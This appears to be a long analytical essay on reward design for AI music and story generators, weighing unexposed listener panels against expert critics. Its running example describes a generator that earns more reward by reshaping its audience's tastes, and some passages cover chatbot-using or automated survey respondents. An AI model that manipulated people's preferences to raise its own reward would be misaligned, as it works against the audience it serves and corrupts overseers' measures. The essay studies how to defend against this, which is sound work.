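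A panel that has heard no AI-made music also protects against taste changes caused by rival generators. Suppose a rival pushes B for two rounds before this generator's first release. People who have heard other AI-made music but not this generator's will already value B at 9, so a panel of them selects it, while people who have heard no AI-made music still value it at 4. Which panel is right depends on whether a taste change caused by a rival is legitimate, and screening raters can't settle that.

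### Listeners who judged alone

The best large demonstration that independent listeners can serve as a measure of quality comes from the Music Lab, a website that offered free songs by little-known bands. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used the site to find out why hits are so hard to predict. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for American teenagers and young adults, chose among 48 songs, which they could play, rate from one to five stars and then download.

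One in five participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid, then with each world's songs listed from most to least downloaded.

In every world, downloads were concentrated on fewer songs than among the independent listeners, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

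The independent group had 1,441 people in the first run and 1,446 in the second. To measure how much such groups differ by chance, Salganik and colleagues split the group in half at random 1,000 times. The halves, of about 700 people each, agreed on the songs' shares more closely than two worlds of the same size did. So a panel of moderate size can give a fairly repeatable ranking if its members can't see one another's choices. A live reward from a service with public charts partly measures the effect of early luck on a song's popularity.

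The experiment shielded listeners from other people's choices, but an anchor also has to exclude tastes acquired from the generator's earlier works. The experiment didn't test this, since all 48 songs were new to nearly everyone and most participants played only one of them.

The methods for keeping the data clean apply more directly. Salganik and colleagues worried that friends would recommend particular songs to each other, making the group less independent. They asked people how they had heard of the experiment, and discarded the data of anyone who said a friend had recommended a song or band, or who had heard about it through one of the bands. They also discarded anything people did after logging off or after two hours, since by then they might have talked about the music. But they let everybody take part, so nobody had a reason to lie to get in. A developer can do the same by paying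 exposed applicants for a full session and leaving out their answers.

### What rating does to the raters

Survey researchers ask whether answering questions changes how people answer later ones, an effect they call panel conditioning. Pew Research Center (2021), which runs a large survey panel in the United States, tested this in 2019 and 2020 by giving some members several more surveys than others. It concluded that conditioning adds no significant error to the panel's estimates. It found no bias in answers about news consumption, political discussion, party loyalty or voting, though joining the panel slightly raised voter registration.

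Questions of preference are closer to judgments of taste. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) compared experienced respondents with novices on hard questions about attitudes and preferences. Novices said "don't know" significantly more often, but the preferences of those who did answer did not differ systematically between the groups. This makes it less likely that experience with questionnaires spoils a rater. According to NORC, an American survey research organisation, experienced panellists do learn shortcuts, such as answering "no" when a "yes" would bring more questions. Repetition can also improve answers by giving people time to think, or make them worse if earlier surveys changed people's attitudes.

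That reassurance applies more to repeated questioning than to repeated listening. Answering a survey about the news doesn't expose someone to more news, but a music panellist hears the very songs whose influence the panel is meant to exclude. Suppose, as a worst case, that hearing two B songs in a session changes a rater as much as two rounds of B change the audience. Someone who rates 20 B songs would then give the first two a 4 and the other eighteen a 9, for an average of 8.5. Stopping after five songs would lower the average to 7, and it would stay at 4 only if the rater heard no more than two.

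Tastes presumably change more slowly than that, and a developer can check by shuffling the songs separately for each rater and comparing the scores that B songs receive early and late in the session. If the late scores are higher, the developer discards them and lowers the limit. Adding human-made songs to the session also reduces the dose, but it uses rater time on works the developer doesn't need scored.

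### Raters who use AI

Developers often recruit raters through crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small tasks for pay, but some of those people now give the tasks to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on two such platforms. They identified chatbot use from participants' own admissions and from records of participants copying the questions and pasting in outside text. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, which many academics use, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%, and the Mechanical Turk workers had completed at least 100 approved tasks, so a long record of accepted work doesn't guarantee that raters do the work themselves.

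Those figures describe written answers. Xu and Malkin don't know whether the same people also used AI for multiple-choice questions, which are closer to choosing between two songs. They did find signs of carelessness among the flagged participants, only 67% of whom passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. The two groups also differed on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. Random clicking explains these results as well as AI use does.

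Fully automated respondents seem rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected AI agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The detected responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than modern chatbots. The quality of human answers varied much more between platforms. Platforms that recruit their own members did best and, despite higher prices, cost the least per usable answer.

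*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Prolific funded that study and a Prolific employee led it. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots can pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. Agents may also be becoming more common on survey platforms. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes that his company, CloudResearch, has now found fully autonomous agents on its platforms after earlier finding none. CloudResearch sells survey samples, so it has an interest in the subject too.

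Researchers may miss many of the AI-written answers that crowd workers submit. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed some written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers overlooked them.

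For an anchor, a rater who clicks at random is a smaller problem than one who relays a chatbot's choice. Random clicks pull every comparison towards 50–50, but a chatbot's leanings don't cancel out however many raters use it. Developers can make relaying a chatbot's choice harder. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by AI and by trained writers and had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers ran the explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used a chatbot to write them. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a study of short stories, raters had to spend 45 seconds on the page before they could continue. This doesn't prove that they read the story, but it removes the incentive to rush.

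### How many people it takes

A developer who wants to know whether the public prefers one song to another needs enough votes to tell a real preference from luck. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a preference where none exists, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true share preferring the better song is p, the number of votes is

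n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.8416 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a preference of 55 to 45, this comes to 783 votes. The votes must be independent, so they have to come from 783 different people. If each person judges 20 pairs, the same 783 people settle 20 comparisons.

| True preference | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 55 to 45 | 783 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,904 |

Careless raters increase the number of votes needed. If 8% of raters click at random, a 55–45 preference looks like 54.6 to 45.4, and the developer needs 925 votes. If 83.7% do, it looks like 50.8 to 49.2, and the developer needs nearly 30,000. Assuming that 83.7% click at random is an extreme reading of the Mechanical Turk figure, since people who paste in written answers may still listen to songs, but it shows why the choice of platform matters more than the price.

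A reward model can learn from many pairs with about one vote each, so it doesn't need enough votes to settle every pair. In Ban and colleagues' test, a generator trained with a reward model built from 100,000 votes was nearly as good as one trained with a reward model built from all 5 million. At 20 votes per person, collecting 100,000 votes takes 5,000 new people, so a developer who repeats this every month needs 60,000 people a year. With a limit of two votes per person, each round takes 50,000 people.

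The cost depends mostly on how long a work takes to judge. The short-story raters earned a base payment of $3 for a 20-minute task, and Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour. If comparing two pictures takes a minute, 20 comparisons cost $3 to $5 per person, and 100,000 cost $15,000 to $25,000 before platform fees. Comparing two three-minute songs takes six minutes, so 100,000 comparisons at $15 an hour cost $150,000. If a novel takes eight hours to read, comparing two takes sixteen hours and costs $240, and 100,000 comparisons cost $24 million. Rotating panels are affordable for pictures, expensive for songs and prohibitively expensive for long fiction, unless people judge extracts. Volunteers are cheaper but do less. The independent listeners in the Music Lab played fewer than four songs each on average, so at that rate 100,000 listens would take about 26,000 people.

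### The people who are left

Once a music generator is popular, people who have never heard its work are unusual. They may be older, listen less, or dislike the kind of music it makes. Suppose half the audience are heavy listeners, who value A at 8 and B at 3, and half are light listeners, who value A at 4 and B at 5. The averages are 6 for A and 4 for B, as in the original example. If the generator has reached 90% of the heavy listeners and 30% of the light ones, only one unexposed person in eight is a heavy listener. A panel of unexposed people then values A at 4.5 and B at 4.75 on average, so it selects B, although the audience as a whole values A more.

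The standard remedy is to weight the answers. In a panel of 800, each of the 100 heavy listeners counts as four people, and each of the 700 light listeners counts as a little over half a person. The averages return to 6 and 4, but the panel now has only the precision of about 350 evenly weighted people, because the 100 heavy listeners carry half the weight. Weighting also assumes that the heavy listeners the generator missed have the same tastes as those it reached, which is doubtful if the missed listeners avoided the generator on purpose.

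Deezer may soon provide a pool of this kind. Wendel (2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*) announces a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let listeners exclude fully AI-made tracks from search. Deezer already keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. People who turn the switch on will have heard less AI music than others, and Deezer will have a record of it. The pool could be large, since 41% of streaming users in a survey said they wanted such a filter, but it could also be biased because its members will have chosen to avoid AI music.

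Drawing panellists from randomly held-out users avoids the problem, because they resemble the rest of the audience on every trait, including unmeasured ones. But as more of them hear the songs elsewhere, those still unexposed differ more from everyone else.

### Works that need a second hearing

An unexposed rater meets each work for the first time, and some good works don't please people at first. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, gives hip-hop as an example. DJ Kool Herc looped the drum breaks of funk records at a Bronx party in August 1973, but gatekeepers dismissed the style for years, and it took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. Knight imagines a recommendation algorithm in 1978 that plays early hip-hop to fans of disco and funk. They respond coolly, because an unfamiliar sound takes several encounters to enjoy, and the algorithm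 stops recommending it. The algorithm predicts those listeners' reactions at that moment accurately, but it prevents a great genre from getting started.

The economic idea behind this is consumption capital, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed in the 1980s. Past experience of a good works like an investment that raises later enjoyment of it. Someone who has listened to jazz for ten years gets more from a jazz record than a newcomer. In Knight's model, enjoyment eventually falls as people hear too much of the same thing, so it follows an inverted U. Platforms miss the rising part because they run tests for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. In the model, a recommender that makes some mistakes can serve listeners better in the long run than an accurate one, because its mistakes introduce them to things they will come to like. Too many mistakes make it worse again.

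Knight's model concerns recommenders, but the argument also applies to a panel that scores new songs, because the panellists are in the same position as the 1978 test audience. They will give B a 4 in every round, even if B is a demanding style that anyone who kept listening would have come to enjoy.

One remedy is to play panellists each song several times over a few weeks before they vote, which separates songs that grow on people from songs with a gimmick that wears off. But the replays also teach the panellists to like B, as sketches would in a baseline survey, and the anchor then produces the same result as a live reward. A panel can't give tastes time to develop and also exclude tastes that develop through exposure to the generator's output.

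When human musicians already make a style, a developer can recruit raters who know it well from human-made works and have never heard the generator. For hip-hop in 1978, that would have meant asking people who went to block parties in the Bronx, and they would have liked what they heard. This is a strong reason to screen raters for exposure to the generator and not to the genre. This approach doesn't help with a style that only the generator makes, since everyone who has learned to enjoy that style learned it from the generator.

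Fresh panels make the opposite error on the falling side of Knight's curve, because new panellists aren't tired of what the generator has already released. If listeners grow bored with A after eight rounds, a fresh panel will still give it a 6, and the generator will keep making it. A developer can detect this by watching whether the audience plays A less, although acting on that signal partly reintroduces the live reward.

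First impressions may also be weakly held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their recorded choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many had little attachment to their choices, though it doesn't show that the choices were random, since people may trust a screen that reports their own answer. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the votes used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the votes halved the strength of the reward signal, but results on the standard accuracy test hardly changed. So a panel can still work with some unreliable raters, but a developer who relies on that test won't notice when there are too many.

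### Running out of unexposed people

AI-made work is now so common that few people can have avoided it. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and the share was growing faster each year. In a July 2026 sample, Pew Research Center found AI writing in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that the video-editing company Kapwing classed 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-made junk.

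Music is a useful case because AI songs make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. By the summer of 2026, they had grown to about half of Deezer's new uploads, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. But 85% of their streams are fraudulent, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, and they account for perhaps 0.2% of real listening. Even at that share, someone who plays 1,000 tracks at random has an 86% chance of hearing at least one AI song.

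Asking people doesn't reveal who has been exposed to AI-made work. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. These are different groups of people, and the count comes from Deezer's own detector, but the gap is large. In the Ipsos survey, 32% said they had never listened to fully AI-made music, down seven points from a year earlier. People are also bad at recognising AI-made work. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% couldn't tell AI songs from human ones, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies of text, pictures and sound in which people did only slightly better than guessing.

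People also claim to know things they have never encountered. In the Music Lab survey, 15.5% of participants said they had heard of, or knew well, a band that Salganik and colleagues had invented, a higher share than for two of the three real bands on the list. A developer can measure such false claims by including invented works in its own questionnaire, but this won't identify people who have heard the generator's output without knowing it. Listening logs are much better evidence for the listening they record.

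Screening errors matter more as the generator spreads. The table assumes a target of 5,000 panellists and a screen that passes all unexposed people and 10% of exposed people. The last two columns use the values from the song example.

| Audience that has heard B | People to screen | Exposed share of panel | Panel's favourite before round 6 | From round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,100 | 2% | A | C |
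| 50% | 9,100 | 9% | A | C |
| 80% | 17,900 | 29% | B | C |
| 95% | 34,500 | 66% | B | B |

A screening questionnaire that works well for a new generator fails for a famous one, and the developer pays more for a worse panel. Running out of people who have never encountered any AI-made work is less serious, because an anchor for one generator needs only people who haven't encountered that generator's work. Hearing one track probably doesn't change anyone's taste, so a developer could accept people who have heard only a few of its songs, if it has tested how many songs it takes to change a rater's scores.

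The developer can also set aside a supply of unexposed raters before the first release. A new panel of 5,000 each month would use 600,000 people in ten years, which is 0.6% of a service with 100 million users. The developer would have to keep the generator's songs from all of them until their turn came, and replace anyone who heard the songs elsewhere.

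## Using panels of expert critics

Unexposed raters are beginners with every new style, so they tend to mark down works that take time to enjoy. Expert critics have usually learned to enjoy demanding styles from human artists, often before the generator existed. A developer who trains a generator on critics' judgments also needs far fewer judges, but then a few people's taste decides what a large audience hears.

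Suppose critics in the song example value A at 5, B at 2 and C at 7, whatever the audience has heard. The generator then has no reason to push B. It releases C from the first round, five rounds before the audience would have come to like it. Judged by the tastes the audience would have had without the generator, ten rounds of C are worth 5 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 55, compared with 60 for ten rounds of A and 75 for A followed by C. Ten rounds of C would have been worth 62 if the audience had come to like C one round earlier, and 20 if it never had. Following the critics therefore works well only if the public soon comes to agree with them.

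### From separate opinions to a score

Psychologists' standard method for measuring creativity is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She defined a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The researcher gives people the same task, such as writing a story to go with a drawing, and asks experts in the field to rate the results. The experts work alone, rate the works relative to each other, and use their own sense of what is creative. If they agree well enough, the researcher averages their ratings, and a developer could use that average as a reward.

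Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe the consensual assessment technique (CAT) as a gold standard whose reliability depends on how researchers run it. Researchers must decide whom to count as an expert. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, conclude from earlier research that novices may be poor judges, but that "quasi-experts", people between novices and full experts, may be a workable compromise. Researchers must also decide what to tell the judges. In an experiment described in *A CAT with Caveats*, 16 professional graphic designers rated 60 artworks for creativity, and those told to discount technical execution agreed with one another more. Without that instruction, a panel's originality scores may partly reflect craft.

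Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, written κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Judges who choose between two works at random agree half the time and have a κ of 0, so two judges who agree on 70% of pairs have a κ of 0.4. When κ is high, a few judges are enough to find out what the group thinks, but the group may still be wrong, since judges with the same training may share the same blind spots.

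A developer can also give judges a rubric, which is a list of qualities to score separately. In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles rated 56 painters from 0 to 20 on composition, drawing, colour and expression (Ginsburgh, 2003, *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*). Rembrandt got 15, 6, 17 and 12, and Michelangelo got 8, 17, 4 and 8. De Piles never added up the scores, but a generator trains on a single number, so a developer who uses a rubric has to combine them. The rubric makes the criteria explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weights. With equal weights Rembrandt wins by 50 to 37, but Michelangelo wins if drawing counts for more than about 2.2 times as much as each of the other qualities.

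Rubrics for fiction work in a similar way. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, use data from two of them. One has 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from the Torrance test of creative thinking, and a story's score is the number of yes answers. The other is based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's theory of creativity and asks for ratings of qualities such as originality and narrative voice. The separate scores also show a developer why a story did well. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes several existing reward models for stories because they give only a score or a preference, without an explanation.

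As with other raters, the developer needs a reward model to predict the experts' judgments during training. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. They assumed that each edited version was better than the original, and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. On 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections, the model's choices matched the human judgment 74% of the time, averaged over the collections. GPT-4o's choices, without training for the task, matched 41% of the time.

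The model's accuracy varied widely around the average. It was right on 99.8% of pairs in a collection that compared human writing with AI writing, where an ordinary AI detector got 100%. It was right on 67% of pairs in which people had written both texts, and on 51% of pairs judged by the general public, which is about chance. None of the other systems tested reached 60% on the publicly judged pairs, so some of the failure may come from inconsistent votes.

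Chakrabarty and colleagues also had nine professional writers check the reward model's choices. For each of 100 AI drafts, a language model produced 20 edited versions, and the writers ranked the original, a random edit and the version the reward model scored highest. The top-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The writers agreed with the model's ordering in 66% of comparisons. An individual writer agreed 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The model would therefore give a generator little guidance late in training, when its candidates all score about the same.

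### What experts and general readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides the most detailed evidence on expert judgments of AI fiction. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers had 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in their prompts, with no further training, a method called in-context prompting.

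The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, half about overall quality and half about closeness to the author's style. The writers never judged their own passages. These are the results for quality:

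| AI passages | Readers | Odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. When there are only two options, that is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 sounds like a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing, but it corresponds to the experts picking the human passage about 73% of the time. (The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned model, and the two for prompted text follow from the odds ratios.)

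The general readers barely agreed, but as a group they clearly preferred the AI passages. If each reader picks the group's favourite with the same probability, that probability is 82% for the experts judging prompted text and 64% for the general readers. A majority of three experts would then pick the experts' favourite 91% of the time. It would take about 21 general readers to pick theirs as reliably.

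Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, count each pair by majority vote. Their experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI had only been prompted, and the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. A separate group of 131 lay judges chose the AI passage in 56% of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9% after. The study doesn't appear to be an independent replication, because both papers describe 28 writers, the same 50 authors and the same ethics approval. The expert figures are also consistent, since three judges who each pick the human passage 73% of the time would have a majority for it about 82% of the time.

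The other evidence that AI writing wins blind comparisons is weaker. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports that a professional screenwriter preferred AI scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs. Someone choosing at random would have about a 30% chance of picking the AI script at least 9 times.

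Experts and lay readers also gave different reasons for their judgments. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in a passage imitating David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and discussed point of view, imagery and sentence structure. Different experts often praised or criticized the same feature.

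### Two kinds of reader

Marco and colleagues looked for such differences in readers' choices instead of their explanations. They combined five datasets in which 101 people had rated 1,471 human and AI stories. For each story they measured 17 features, including sentence length, ease of reading, range of themes and how much the emotional tone varied. They began from the idea that a reader's liking for a story is a weighted sum of its features:

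liking = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is the amount of one feature in the story, and each w is that feature's importance to the reader. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted readers' choices better than a simple linear model, so the researchers trained a forest for each reader and used it to estimate the importance of each feature.

They then grouped readers by these importances, without using information about who the readers were. Two groups emerged. One, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, cared more about range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetoric and changes in emotional tone. Literature students fell into both groups.

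Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two panels of experts in 13% and 2%. Some of this difference may come from the texts rather than the readers' taste, because the business students compared AI synopses with those of average writers, while the expert panels compared AI stories with the work of the novelist Patricio Pron or with stories from *The New Yorker*. It is still plausible that experts and lay readers reward different things, because this matches what the readers in the MFA experiment wrote, and a reward that averages both groups may suit neither.

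### Winning the critics over

Critics read, watch or listen for a living, so they are likely to encounter a popular generator's work earlier than most people. A developer can screen them for exposure as it would any panel, but has fewer replacements for those it rejects.

The experts' change of preference after fine-tuning probably isn't an example of a generator capturing its judges, because they judged blind and the main thing that changed was the text. Before fine-tuning, passages that an AI detector scored as more machine-like did worse with the experts, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. Afterwards clichés accounted for almost none of it, and the detector flagged 3% of the AI passages instead of 97%. The model had stopped doing things the experts had disliked all along, and an anchor should allow a generator a higher reward for that. Still, a developer can't count on experts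 to prefer human work. Agreement within a panel also doesn't show that it will resist a generator, since the experts' κ for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 as their preference swung towards the AI.

Their standards may have started to change later. A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which of their preferred passages came from AI. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability". Some began to value writing for the writer's effort and intentions instead of the finished text. A developer who kept these writers on its panel would be scoring new works by standards that its own generator had helped to change, although in this case the change might well lower the generator's scores. It would be safer not to tell judges who made a work until they have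 left the panel.

Small panels have a further weakness. Experts are expensive: the MFA readers earned $75 for ten judgments of quality, so 100,000 judgments would cost $750,000. A developer will therefore be tempted to use few of them, and a generator can learn their personal habits. Suppose each critic has a private liking or dislike for each of 100 features, such as second-person narration, that typically adds or subtracts about two points. Most of this cancels out when many critics judge the same works:

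| Critics on the panel | Bonus for the most favoured of the 100 features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 points |
| 28 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points |

The model will learn to use the favoured feature constantly. A developer can detect this by training on one set of critics and testing the results on another, who won't reward the first set's individual preferences. The test won't detect a preference that nearly all critics share. The 28 MFA readers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and had mostly trained at a handful of programmes, so they probably shared several such preferences.

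### Whose taste, and by what right

The charge of elitism combines three questions: whose taste sets the reward, who chose those people, and what entitles them to overrule an audience that likes something else. Developers can answer the first by publishing a list of judges. The other two are harder to answer because the people who actually choose the judges are often outside the project.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model had learned only from AI paragraphs and edits to them, so it had no basis for scoring excellent human prose. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in prestigious magazines such as *The Paris Review*, each scored 7.5. The researchers chose the scores, but prize juries and magazine editors in effect chose which writing the model would learn to treat as excellent. After retraining, the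 model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and AI models working from short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence that the model generalizes, because it had seen only five of the 50 authors. One would also expect this result from a model that had learned to associate prize-winning prose with a 10.

The best-known defence of expert authority is David Hume's 1757 essay on taste. Hume accepted that beauty depends on human feeling, but argued that some people judge it better than others. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, fine perception and practice, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. On this view, critics may overrule an audience because their verdict predicts what people would enjoy if they had the same practice, and lasting admiration for the works they praised is the evidence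 that they were right.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in the 1970s that taste follows upbringing, education and social class, and that the tastes of privileged groups are treated as good taste in general. Knowing what to admire brings status, which gives people a reason to defend the ranking. English, in *The Economics of Cultural Awards*, likewise treats prizes as signals of quality and as symbolic capital, or prestige that people can accumulate and use. If Bourdieu is right, a panel of critics imposes one class's taste, and the lasting fame of the works it admires is weak evidence of their quality, because the same class runs the schools and publishers that keep them famous.

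Hume and Bourdieu can both explain why Marco and colleagues' experts formed their own group, but they disagree over whether anyone with enough practice would come to share the experts' taste, or only people with the same background. A developer could test this by giving ordinary listeners from different backgrounds several months of practice with human-made works and checking whether their judgments converge on the critics'.

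Experts' standards also change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who showed that American writing programmes went from teaching "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Cowen (2000) argues that the tastes of critics and the public have diverged. Both admired Mozart, but critics rate the modern composer Elliott Carter above Michael Jackson, who sells far more records. If the gap has widened, a reward based on critics would satisfy a modern audience less than it would have satisfied one in Mozart's time.

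Even if Hume is right, critics have no special authority over what a work is for. A listener who wants calm, familiar music while cooking isn't making a mistake that more musical training would correct.

### Prizes and the test of time

Hume's view implies that experts' verdicts should hold up over the years. Ginsburgh tested this with films released between 1950 and 1980, comparing the winners of four awards with three late-1990s lists of the best films ever made.

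| Award | Winners | Winners on all three later lists |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar for best film | 31 | 8 |
| New York Film Critics Circle | 29 | 4 |
| Golden Globes | 65 | 6 |
| National Board of Review | 31 | 2 |

In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy, which awards the Oscars, passed over the film that the later lists favoured. In 1952 it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and didn't even nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three. Some misses were unavoidable because two great films can come out in the same year, but Ginsburgh found that this doesn't explain most of them. Experts also compiled the later lists, so the comparison shows that later experts disagreed with earlier ones, but not who was right.

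Ginsburgh also studied the Booker Prize for novels, using the number of editions in print 11 to 20 years later as a sign of lasting quality. Between 1969 and 1982, the winner did better than the other shortlisted novels in three of 14 cases, worse in nine, and equally well in two. If doing better means beating every other book on a shortlist of five, picking the winner at random would do about as well. The comparison doesn't test whether the jury was good at choosing the shortlist.

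His third case shows that the procedure affects even highly trained judges. At the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, 12 finalists play in random order, two each evening. Between 1952 and 1991, those who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to be ranked near the top, even though the order can't have affected how good they were. Higher-ranked finalists later appeared in more record catalogues and got better ratings from critics, although talent could explain both. A developer can prevent this kind of error by giving each judge the works in a different random order, as a careful consensual assessment does.

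These results weaken the case for rewarding a generator by critics' first impressions, which are poor at picking the one best work. They don't show that audiences' first impressions are better. Films that earned more at the time were more likely to be on a later list, but earnings did not vary with the number of lists a film was on. A developer could instead train a reward model on older works whose reputation has settled, including works that early juries overlooked, such as those by painters whom the Paris Salon rejected. The generator can't affect how long those works have lasted, but a model trained on them would have learned little about new styles.

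Prizes also change what people make. The Conversation's *Eye on the prize* describes research by Gabriel Rossman and Oliver Schilke on films designed to win Oscars. Their makers give up some popular appeal for a chance at a prize, and most end up worse off than if they hadn't tried. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays but only the winner collects. Training a generator on critics' scores would push all its work toward their taste. The developer would lose some of its audience, and the audience would lose the 20 points between 55 and 75 in the song example.

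### Sharing the decision

Developers don't have to choose between critics and the public. They can form a mixed jury and give critics a share w of the total weight, with unexposed raters taking the rest. Before round 6 the scores are:

A = 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

B = 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

C = 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w

C overtakes A only if the critics have more than two thirds of the weight. With any smaller share, the generator releases A until round 6 and C afterwards, and the audience gets the full 75. The critics don't improve on a clean panel of unexposed raters here, but they protect against a contaminated one. If the critics have a third of the weight, the panel can tolerate up to 44% of its raters having heard two rounds of B, instead of 25%, as long as the critics haven't come to like B.

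Critics can also decide which works are good enough without ranking them. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013) suggest in *Nominees, winners, and losers* that prize-givers choose about five works and reward them equally, because winners so often turn out no better than the other nominees. A developer could similarly have critics pass every song they value at 5 or more, so that A and C qualify and B doesn't. The audience's live response can then decide between A and C, and the generator earns the most by releasing each for five rounds. But if critics valued B at 5, it would pass too, and the generator would again gain by changing the audience's taste.

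A mixed jury's average score can hide strong disagreement, as it did with the LAION predictor. In round 1, weighting the two groups equally gives A 5.5, C 4.5 and B 3, so C looks mediocre although it is the critics' clear favourite. A developer can instead keep the two scores separate, train one reward model on each group's judgments, and have the generator make some works for each group. The developer can identify the groups from the judgments themselves, as Marco and colleagues did, and so doesn't have to decide in advance who is an expert.

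Listeners could then choose their jury. Critics would influence only the people who asked for their guidance, which addresses the question of authority more directly than the other remedies do. Suppose one listener in ten already shares the critics' tastes. In round 1, these listeners would get C, which they enjoy at 7, instead of A, which they enjoy at 5. Everyone else would still get A.

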